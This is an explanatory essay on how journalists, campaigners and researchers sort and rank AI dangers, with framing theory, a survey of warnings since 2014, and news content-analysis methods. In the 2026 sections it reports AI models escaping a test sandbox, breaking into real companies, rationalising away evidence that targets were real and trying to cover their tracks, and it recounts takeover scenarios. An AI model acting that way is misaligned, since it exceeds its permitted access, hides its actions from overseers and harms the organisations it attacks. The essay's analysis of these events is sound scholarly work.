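# How popular writing groups and ranks AI dangers, and why it matters for policy

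## What it means to group and rank AI dangers

Journalists, campaigners and researchers who write about artificial intelligence (AI) for the general public usually group several of its dangers under one heading, give some more space than others and leave some out. Scholars of media and of AI governance study these choices because they may affect what people worry about and which laws governments pass. Much of their vocabulary comes from older research on political news.

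Consider six harms:

- A lender's AI model turns down a loan applicant because of bias.
- Someone publishes a deepfake, a synthetic image or recording of a real person.
- A worker loses a job to automation.
- Hackers use AI to break into a company.
- A teenager comes to harm through conversations with a chatbot.
- An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, escapes from its operators.

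Several AI dangers have recent examples. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million over allegations that its lending models could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). That November, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. In July 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported, OpenAI models trying to solve a test problem escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

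### Three ways to sort the same list

One can sort the list by time. Writers often call the harms that AI already causes immediate harms. On this list, those are the loan decision, the deepfake, the cyberattack and the teenager. Until recently, most people would have classed the escaped agent as a future harm, along with large-scale job losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, only signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. Writers' lists of future harms also tend to include catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm such as mass casualties, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

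This division influences the choice of remedy. Existing law can address a present harm because it has victims and often a culprit. Massachusetts, for example, pursued Earnest under the consumer-protection and fair-lending laws that bind any lender. Nobody can be sued yet for a future harm, so the remedies are things like tests before release, safety research and limits on how fast companies build. Dangers can move from the future group to the present one, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop. The Hugging Face break-in, five months after the report appeared, fell well short of that definition, but anyone who sorts by time now has to count at least the smaller escapes as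 present dangers.

Sorting by cause groups the dangers differently. The deepfake and the cyberattack both count as misuse, the harm people do by deliberately using AI for bad ends, and the remedies aim at users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, describes how the company disrupted hostile operations and shared intelligence with the authorities. The escaped agent is a failure of the system itself, so the remedies lie in how the developer trains and tests its models. The lost job fits neither group, since an employer who automates a post is not a criminal and the machine may be working perfectly. The loan decision fits both, because the model produced the unequal outcomes and Massachusetts alleged that the company had not tested it for them and had trained it on arbitrary human decisions.

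Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in *The AI Risk Repository*. The 2026 version of their database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications, coded by cause. In these classifications, 42% of the coded risks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to people. For another 21%, the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between the two.

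People can also change their minds about the cause of a single event. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer analysis, it called them misalignment, a mismatch between how a model behaves and how its developers want it to behave. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. The remedy for an operational failure is to seal off the test environment, while misalignment calls for changes to training and new tests of behaviour. Anthropic worked on both, and it still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

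Sorting the list by who is hurt changes the pairs again. The loan applicant, the person in the deepfake and the teenager are individuals, while the worker is one of many in an occupation. The cyberattack and the escaped agent both strike organisations that run computer systems. A company like Hugging Face needs better security and an early warning whether the intruder is a criminal with an AI tool or a model that has left its test. The individuals need some means of redress, which is easy to overlook when dangers are sorted by cause. Massachusetts alleged, for example, that Earnest had sent applicants inaccurate notices that kept them from understanding their own creditworthiness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a related scheme that sorts by what is hurt. It draws on an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and separates harms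 to rights, physical safety and economic assets.

### The basic terms

Grouping means placing several harms under one heading. Merging goes further by giving different harms one name, so that readers can no longer tell them apart. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread use of AI across society, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from the models themselves.

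Omission means leaving a harm out, whether deliberately or by oversight. *How news media frame data risks* (Nguyen, 2023) sorts the risks in American and British technology news from 2010 to 2021 into privacy invasion and surveillance, biased data and discrimination, cybersecurity, and "information disorder". Job loss, harm to teenagers and escaped AI agents have no category of their own because the study was limited to the risks of data-driven technology. A reader who sees only the finished list may assume it covers the whole problem.

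Ranking means giving some harms more prominence or priority than others. A writer can do this openly, by calling one danger the most urgent, or only through the order in which dangers appear and the space each one gets. Reporters rank the contents of a story when they choose its headline and first paragraph, even if they don't intend to.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Two theories from communication research give reason to expect that ordering and wording matter. Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people consider important, as distinct from their opinions about those issues. An issue's salience is the importance people give it relative to other issues.

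McCombs and Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on. They also coded the campaign coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town, and classed items as major based on length and position. A television story was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. The correlation between the emphasis in major items and the voters' list of important issues was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

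That number does not prove the effect, as McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote. The tables list only five main issues, and they compare voters as a group with the media as a group, so they cannot connect any one person's reading with that person's worries. McCombs and Shaw considered whether the press and voters had simply reacted to the same events, but thought it implausible because few voters could observe a national campaign except through the media. That reasoning applies only partly to AI. Nearly everyone will encounter an escaped agent only in the news, but many people use chatbots every day, and some have seen work in their own trade disappear. Later comparisons between media and public rankings have mostly found correlations of 0.5 or more, which is still substantial.

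Framing concerns how a text presents an issue once the issue is on the agenda. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral standing or its remedy. By "salient" he meant noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, not important to the public as measured in a poll. His example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reports using this frame presented civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

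The Massachusetts press release on Earnest has all four elements. The problem is that marginalised borrowers risked being refused loans or given worse terms, the cause is that the company neither tested nor controlled its models, the judgement is that this was unfair, and the remedy is a set of new rules for the company. Earnest had to stop using a variable based on the average loan-default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. A lender could instead frame the same variable as an ordinary predictor of repayment, which would leave hardly any problem to remedy.

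Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that wording can change choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as leaving 400 to die, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it. Entman also argued that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. But he warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience, because readers bring their own beliefs to it. Finding the "AI arms race" frame in a thousand articles therefore does not show that it influenced their readers.

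### Expert groupings as a yardstick

To judge what popular writing merges or omits, researchers need a list to hold it against. The most useful one is the second half of the MIT database, where Slattery and colleagues sort risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 narrower subdomains. The domains, with the definitions of the MIT AI Risk Initiative in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* in shortened form, are:

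1. Discrimination and toxicity: unfair treatment, harmful content, and systems that work worse for some groups than for others.
2. Privacy and security: leaks of sensitive information, and weaknesses that attackers can exploit in AI systems.
3. Misinformation: false information that misleads people and erodes a shared sense of reality.
4. Malicious actors: deliberate use of AI for disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks or weapons.
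5. Human-computer interaction: overreliance on AI, and loss of human agency.
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm: inequality, concentrated power, worse jobs, failures of governance and damage to the environment.
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations: systems that pursue the wrong goals, have dangerous capabilities or simply do not work reliably.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has only three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy. The six harms fall into the two schemes as follows.

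| Harm | MIT domain | Category in the international report |
|---|---|---|
| Biased loan decision | Discrimination and toxicity | None |
| Deepfake | Malicious actors | Malicious use |
| Job lost to automation | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Systemic risks |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Malicious actors | Malicious use |
| Teenager harmed by a chatbot | Human-computer interaction | Systemic risks |
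| Escaped agent | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malfunctions |

The international report leaves out the loan applicant because it now covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The report puts the lost job and the harmed teenager in the same category, and discusses AI companion apps under human autonomy, while MIT puts the two cases in separate domains. MIT's placement of the teenager is also debatable. If the chatbot encouraged a dangerous act, the case could go under toxic content in MIT's first domain, and the database allows a risk to belong to more than one domain.

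The seven domains work well for measuring how much of the range of AI risks a classification covers. Slattery and colleagues found that existing classifications covered on average 8 of the 24 subdomains, and that only 3% included the welfare of AI systems themselves. The domains are a poor guide to priority, because the database has no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is. No one outside the team has yet tested whether independent coders would put the same risk in the same category. This matters now that others use the domains to sort news articles, as *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) does.

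### From text to law

The policy interest in popular writing about AI dangers depends on the assumption that a text raises public concern about a danger, that this concern turns into support for some measure, and that the support helps the measure become law. Allaham and colleagues describe much of this process in their review of earlier research, where they say that coverage influences public opinion, especially on new technologies, and that citizens then influence regulation as voters.

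Close reading and content analysis (systematically sorting texts into categories to count and compare them) show what the texts contain. To study how texts affect people's concerns, researchers can compare coverage with polls, as McCombs and Shaw did, or run experiments that randomly assign people to read different stories and then ask what worries them. Random assignment can show whether the stories caused the concerns, which a correlation can't, though often only for a single reading and a short time afterwards. Experiments are also the natural test of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms.

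Polls can show whether the people who worry about a danger are the same people who want a law against it. The better polls use a probability sample, drawn at random from the population, because members of opt-in online panels have chosen to take part. Someone may fear deepfakes but oppose a ban as censorship, or support safety testing without worrying much about AI. Message tests, in which researchers show different people different arguments for the same measure, give better evidence of what changes support.

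The evidence for the last link, from support to law, is mostly case histories. Nguyen points to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Wide coverage put privacy and manipulation on the public agenda, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to explain his company's practices to the US Congress. But a hearing is not a law, and it is hard to tell from such a case whether members of Congress were responding to voters or to the newspapers they read themselves. Politicians also influence coverage. They compete with each other and with journalists over frames, as Entman argued, and a bill is itself news. If a newspaper and a statute group the dangers of AI under the same headings, the reporters may have taken those headings from the legislators.

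## How explainers and open letters have sorted AI dangers since 2014

The articles, open letters and books that have warned the public about AI since 2014 differ in the headings they use, the harms they merge, the harms they leave out and the remedy they name, and all four differences bear on policy. Reading some of them in date order shows how the groupings changed and, in a few cases, why. Only counts of coverage can show how common each grouping was.

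### Superintelligence, 2014 to 2016

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, warned newspaper readers about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. They imagined it outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that nobody understands. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

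That sentence sorts dangers by both time and cause, with the near danger coming from people and the distant one from the machine. A reader who accepts it learns to think of loss of control as a later problem. But a fairly ordinary system could escape its operators' control, and criminals could misuse a superintelligence. Elsewhere in the article, the scientists put autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term. They did not discuss biased decisions, and the remedy they proposed was more research.

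Other warnings that year covered only one kind of danger. *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (Boyle, 2023), an explainer for the news agency AFP, retells two of them. Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race". The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI in a paperclip factory. Its only goal is to maximise output, so it turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. It acts without malice and does exactly what its owners asked.

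In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI beneficial. The accompanying research agenda has a short-term half, on topics such as jobs, legal liability and autonomous weapons, and a long-term half, on controlling superhuman systems. This division by time was in place well before chatbots made AI daily news.

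### Bias in the courts, 2016

A separate line of writing began in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica into software that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit new crimes. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. The scores were right about reoffending 61% of the time, and the error rate was about the same for Black and White defendants, but the software more often overrated the risk of Black defendants and underrated that of White defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants. Among those who did, it had rated 47.7% of White defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

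The investigation has one heading, and its evidence comes from people who had already been through the courts. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, had a plea deal for a year in county jail. The judge saw his risk scores, threw out the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. After the software's designer testified that he had not built it for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months and said that without the score he would probably have given him 18 months in the first place.

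The word "bias" covers two ideas of fairness here. Northpointe, which sold the software, disputed the analysis and defended its test's accuracy. An earlier study by the company's founder had found nearly the same accuracy for Black men (67%) as for White men (69%). ProPublica instead compared how often each kind of mistake affected each group. Statisticians later proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both groups cannot also have equal error rates for both.

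ProPublica's story offers a modest legal remedy from Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, who wanted courts to bar risk assessments unless both sides could see all the data behind them. As an investigation into a single product, the story naturally left out other dangers of AI. But over the next few years other reporters found unequal results in hiring software and facial recognition, and "algorithmic bias" became its own category. Writers on superintelligence and writers on bias cited different experts and kinds of evidence, and had little reason to rank their dangers against each other.

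### Spring 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the two lines of writing together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter known as the pause letter. Its signatories, more than 30,000 by the end of May, asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (Michigan Public, 2023). They supported this request with four questions about machine-made propaganda, job automation, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation.

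The letter thus proposed one main remedy for both present and future harms, and it fits some of them badly. A halt to training stronger models would do nothing about propaganda from models already on sale. The signatories' later requests for regulators, audits and liability rules are more relevant to that problem. None of the letter's four questions is about discrimination.

Two months later, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement lists AI as one danger beside others of different kinds. It doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a signatory could be thinking of terrorists with an AI-designed virus, a machine that nobody can switch off, or both. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that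 the signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

This brevity probably helped to gather names, since a company could agree that extinction matters without agreeing to stop anything. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign the pause letter, but Cheddar, a news outlet, listed senior people from all three among the supporters of the new statement. It also noted that the statement proposes no specific remedy, although Altman and some others had suggested an international regulator like the United Nations' nuclear agency.

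Just after Hinton left Google to speak more freely, the news site Axios asked developers, researchers and regulators for their most plausible fears about AI. Its article, *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes* (2023), has five headings: cyberattacks, scams, disinformation, surveillance and "strongmen", meaning would-be autocrats. All five concern what criminals, companies or governments might do with AI. The introduction mentions experts' warnings that the technology "could turn on humans", but none of the headings covers that risk. Job losses appear only in a bullet point under disinformation, which warns that displaced workers may turn to violent protest.

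The remedies match the headings. Axios's sources suggested legal limits on AI providers, an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (the US agency that approves medicines before sale), or a lighter body to run audits and raise warnings. None of these would address a system that escapes its developers during testing, because each deals with products on the market and the people who sell or use them.

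Officials preferred to group AI dangers by how soon they might occur. Fortune (2023) reported on 3 May that the White House had called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss how to reduce the near-term and long-term risks of their technology. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, used the same two terms and said both kinds of danger were very serious. Others quoted in the coverage worried that talk of superhuman machines, which did not yet exist, was drawing attention away from regulating existing products. The journal *Nature* made the same complaint in an editorial that June.

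Boyle's AFP explainer, from the same season, covers only the extreme scenarios. Its four headings are "Paperclips of doom", "The Terminator", "Deadlier chemicals" and "Species overtaken". Under the third, Boyle described an experiment in which scientists looking for new drugs reversed their software's aim and generated 40,000 potentially poisonous compounds in under six hours. He introduced it as a sign of what large language models such as GPT-3 can do, but the scientists had used a specialised drug-discovery program, which a rule for chatbots would not have covered. Boyle named no remedy. He quoted Joanna Bryson, an AI expert at the Hertie School in Berlin, who could imagine AI helping someone spread a poison faster but called that "just a horrible, awful weapon" rather than an existential threat.

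### The warnings of 2025

By 2025 the best-known warnings had narrowed to superintelligence again, this time with dates and specific demands. *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April, is a month-by-month story in which AI agents speed up research at a fictional American company, a Chinese rival steals a model, and the agents acquire goals of their own. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the machines kill nearly everyone and another in which the company slows down and keeps control. Harms that other writers list separately, such as espionage, job loss and loss of control, follow from one another under dated headings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented the scenario as a forecast and recommended neither ending.

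In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would have goals its makers did not choose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Their account leaves out the question of who controls AI, which was half of the 2014 scheme, because they think a careful company and a reckless government would produce the same result. They recommend an international agreement to stop development, with monitoring of large concentrations of advanced computer chips.

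In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. According to its short preamble, superintelligence could make people economically obsolete, reduce their freedom and control, threaten national security, and possibly cause human extinction. The 2023 letter had treated propaganda and lost jobs as dangers of AI in general. The new statement tied job loss to a technology that did not yet exist, which made one ban look like a remedy for all these dangers, though it would do little for workers already competing with ordinary software.

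### After the break-ins of 2026

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its model, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, had broken into another company's systems during a test. In all three cases, testers had relaxed the models' safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. Only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test. Journalists had to decide which category of AI danger such an event belongs to, and Anthropic itself changed its mind about this.

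At first most explainers treated the break-ins as human error, sorting the dangers by cause and ranking people above machines. *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 4 August 2026) reported security experts' view that the weaknesses lay in test environments that people had built. One executive spoke of "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". CTV News, the Canadian broadcaster, discussed the break-ins alongside AI-related scams, which the FBI said had cost Americans more than $893 million in the previous year. "AI is just the tool," the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told CTV, adding that the people behind it were the ones to watch.

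ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026), by Max Zahn, appeared a week after the Axios piece and gives more space to the other view. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety feared that a rural hospital or an energy grid would be unlikely to withstand models that had defeated a well-defended technology company. But some of Zahn's experts stressed that in each case the model was pursuing an objective people had given it. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, saw cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way". The head of Hugging Face wanted more collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders.

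Researchers disagreed over the label "going rogue", which PBS News used on air. One told Scientific American that it risks hiding the human decisions behind the incidents, because a system asked to hack will hack. She saw a more immediate danger in people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies how AI systems deceive their operators, pointed out that agents at several developers had repeatedly chosen routes that nobody had authorised. Her view supports controls on what developers give their agents, and his supports a closer look at the agents as well.

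The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sorted incidents by severity instead. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the incidents at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control. On such a scale, a break-in can count as a mild case of a grave danger, so nobody has to decide first whether the machine rebelled. Policymakers can also use the scale to compare later incidents with these.

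By the second week of September the same news organisations had reorganised their lists. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post drew over 110 million views, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

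On the same day the site published Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). It has two headings, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it, instead of the five used in 2023. One of its examples, a rogue AI that develops weapons for "nefarious actors", falls under both. The explainer also defines p(doom), insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and warns that some people mean extinction by it while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates of 10% and 20% from two experts may therefore refer to different events.

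Scams, surveillance and disinformation, three of the five headings from May 2023, are missing. The remedies have changed to match. Axios now lists kill switches, safeguards against rogue agents and measures to keep criminals from making biological weapons, and it doubts that companies under pressure from investors will slow down.

On 15 September, Zahn (2026) published a second explainer for ABC News, *What are the top threats posed by AI*. He put loss of control first and described a scenario in which AI takes over infrastructure and "kills millions of people or even all of humanity", a phrase that merges catastrophic with existential risk. In the opening lines, he presented as the remedy the slowdown in development that the heads of the leading companies had just called for. Five weeks earlier, Zahn had quoted an expert who thought science fiction was the wrong comparison. He now wrote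 that the scenario had moved from science fiction into forecasts of the near future, "at least among some AI employees and observers".

His sources disagreed about the danger. Peter Slattery, who led the work on the MIT risk database, found it credible but was unsure whether AI could improve itself in an accelerating loop. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk got more media attention than its likelihood deserved, and argued that shortages of chips and good data would hold the models back. Even so, the article puts the danger first. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, also opens with the possibility that AI escapes human control and threatens humanity's survival.

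Some of the change reflects new facts. Between Zahn's two articles, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, which is harder to describe as a containment failure. But the test environments were no better in August than in September, and Axios published its two-heading list in direct response to statements by one company's employees. Writers seem to have moved the break-ins from one category to another at least as much because of insiders' statements as because of new findings about the break-ins.

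### Ten texts compared

The table compares ten of these texts. They illustrate the range of approaches but are not a representative sample, so they are not evidence of a trend in popular writing as a whole.

| Text | Headings | What the writers merged | What they left out or played down | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-writers, 2014 | Near, medium and long term | Time and cause | Biased decisions | More research |
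| ProPublica, 2016 | Bias in court risk scores | Two meanings of fairness | Dangers outside the courts | Open the data to both sides |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds, loss of control | Present and future harms | Discrimination | Six-month pause, then regulation |
| Axios, May 2023 | Cyberattacks, scams, disinformation, surveillance, strongmen | Job loss with disinformation | Loss of control | Legal limits, a regulator, audits |
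| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | All possible causes of it | Every lesser harm | None |
| Boyle, 2023 | Paperclips, the Terminator, chemicals, species overtaken | Film robots with military drones | Jobs, bias, disinformation | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Obsolescence, lost freedoms, extinction | Harms from existing AI | Conditional prohibition |
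| ABC News, August 2026 | Autonomous hacks | Escapes from tests with hacks over an open connection | Machines with malicious aims | Collaboration among defenders |
| Axios, September 2026 | Weaponised AI, loss of control | Rogue systems with criminals' weapons | Every harm short of catastrophe | Kill switches, safeguards, bioweapon controls |
| Zahn, September 2026 | Loss of control first | Millions of deaths with extinction | Other threats, which come later | A slowdown in development |

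Texts that sort AI dangers under the broadest headings tend to propose either no remedy or a very large one. A writer who warns of extinction can ask for a halt to AI development or for nothing in particular, whereas someone writing about a specific court and piece of software can ask for the data.

### What sorting by time does

Sorting dangers by when they may arrive can make some sound less urgent than the writer intends. Readers can easily take "long-term" to mean that action can wait, but a treaty or a new method for controlling AI may take decades to produce. Hawking and his colleagues used the term while arguing for work to start at once, and Bengio used it in a sentence about how serious the danger was.

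The terms "short-term" and "long-term" also make it easy to treat the two kinds of risk as rivals. The cognitive scientist Marcus does so in the title of *Should we worry more about short-term AI risk or long-term AI risk?*, though he insists that nobody has unlimited time to decide what to do about either. Only an experiment can show whether ordinary readers worry less about a danger because of its label.

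The second problem is that the labels go out of date. The texts of spring 2023 are now three years old, so their labels can be checked. Their near-term items have held up well. Axios listed cyberattacks first, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the site that a huge expansion of them was his biggest near-term worry. By late 2025 Anthropic was reporting a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Voice-cloning scams, second on the list, were already under way when Axios wrote about them.

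Writers' predictions have been less accurate for the dangers they placed further off. Boyle wrote that most disaster scenarios begin when machines outstrip human abilities, escape human control and refuse to be switched off, and added that such machines "do not yet exist". Three years later agents did escape from a test, on a small scale, while trying to finish an assignment. The published accounts describe no refusal to be switched off, so a machine with all three features still does not exist. One of the features does, however, and a reader who had classed all three as long-term had no reason to expect any of them so soon. Hinton had already told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

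Axios's 2023 list sorts mostly by type of harm, so the break-ins, which were cyberattacks, still fit under its first heading. But its underlying assumption, that someone would have to want the damage and type in the right prompts, is out of date. So are its remedies, because a law against malicious users does not cover break-ins by a model whose testers asked it to solve a problem.

Exact dates carry a different risk. *AI 2027* made loss of control sound imminent by putting a year in its title, and if that year passes without catastrophe, critics can say the danger has been refuted even if it is only late. Axios's explainer of September 2026 has a similar problem with timing. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to show that doomsday is not possible yet, but that report predates the break-ins, and the explainer then mentions recent agents that resemble the rogue systems people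 fear.

### Film as a ready-made category

Writers can take a heading from a film without having to explain it. Boyle used the Terminator, the red-eyed cyborg of the 1984 film, as a heading for real autonomous weapons, which Stuart Russell expects to be small, airborne and in swarms. Boyle did so even though he called the cyborg a seductive image for the media and reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had dismissed it as unlikely to exist for decades, if ever. The group considers giving machines decisions over life and death an existential risk, but a reader who dismisses the cyborg may also dismiss the drones.

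Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, describe critics who accuse people concerned with the far future, along with large technology companies, of obsessing over "Terminator-style scenarios" to distract regulators from matters such as data privacy. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) also heard complaints about the influence of such stories when they interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The interviewees described two kinds of negative story, the "existentially spectacular", in which AI surpasses people and takes over, and the "individually threatening", in which it endangers someone's livelihood or safety. They blamed the extremes on hype from the media, science-fiction writers and large technology companies. The researchers recorded which stories the experts believed were dominant but did not check this against the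 stories themselves.

In 2026 the film category also made the break-ins seem less serious, because they didn't fit it. If the danger is a machine that hates people, an agent that hacks a company to pass a test is only a security mistake. HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), would have been a closer comparison. HAL has a mission from its makers and hides information from the crew. When the crew plan to disconnect it, HAL kills most of them because it believes they would put the mission at risk.

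## What studies of news coverage have counted since 2009

In a content analysis, researchers use one rule to select texts, instead of choosing them individually as a close reader would, and another to decide what counts as a danger. Other researchers can then repeat the work and check the numbers. Studies that seem to measure the same thing can disagree because they use different rules.

### How researchers build a count

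In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched two news databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in articles published from January 2009 to September 2018 by five widely read dailies: *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post*.

The search phrase limits everything that follows. A story about court software that mentions only "algorithms" or "risk scores" never enters the sample, however clearly it describes a harm. The outlets matter too. Chuan and colleagues reported 2,485 articles, of which 1,475 came from *The New York Times* and 14 from the *New York Post*, so their results describe one newspaper far more than the other four. (Their figures for the five papers add up to only 2,211. The gap equals the 274 articles from the *Los Angeles Times*, which they may have counted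 twice.)

They then coded 399 articles, sampled at random within each newspaper and year in proportion to its share of the total. In a sample of that size, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The study's codebook, a list of categories with instructions for recognising each one, included risks such as lost jobs, embedded bias, privacy, misuse, technical shortcomings, a "run-away train" and a "Pandora's Box" of unforeseeable effects. It also had three benefits: economic gains, better lives, and less human bias or inequality. An article could fall under several categories. The coders also rated, on a three-point scale, how specifically the article described each risk or benefit.

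Finally, researchers check that different coders reach the same decisions. Simple agreement is a poor test. If one article in ten mentions a risk, two coders who mark "no risk" every time will agree perfectly without reading anything. Most measures therefore correct for chance in some way. Three graduate students coded the same 40 articles, and Chuan and colleagues scored their agreement with a formula by Perreault and Leigh:

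I = √[(A − 1/k) × k/(k − 1)]

A is the share of decisions on which the coders agreed, and k is the number of categories they could choose from. The average score was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.8 means the coders disagreed on 18% of articles. Communication researchers generally accept scores at that level, but a difference of a few points between two categories can easily result from coders disagreeing.

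Researchers can also code articles by computer, which lets them count thousands instead of hundreds, and then compare a sample of the results with human coding.

### Growth before ChatGPT

Chuan and colleagues started with coverage from 2009 because an earlier study had found that it rose sharply from that year. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and marked which of 15 hopes and concerns it expressed.

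AI's share of the newspaper's articles climbed steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not identify the cause, but noted that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists on the future of AI. Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but some worries grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and fears about jobs rose sharply. The worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

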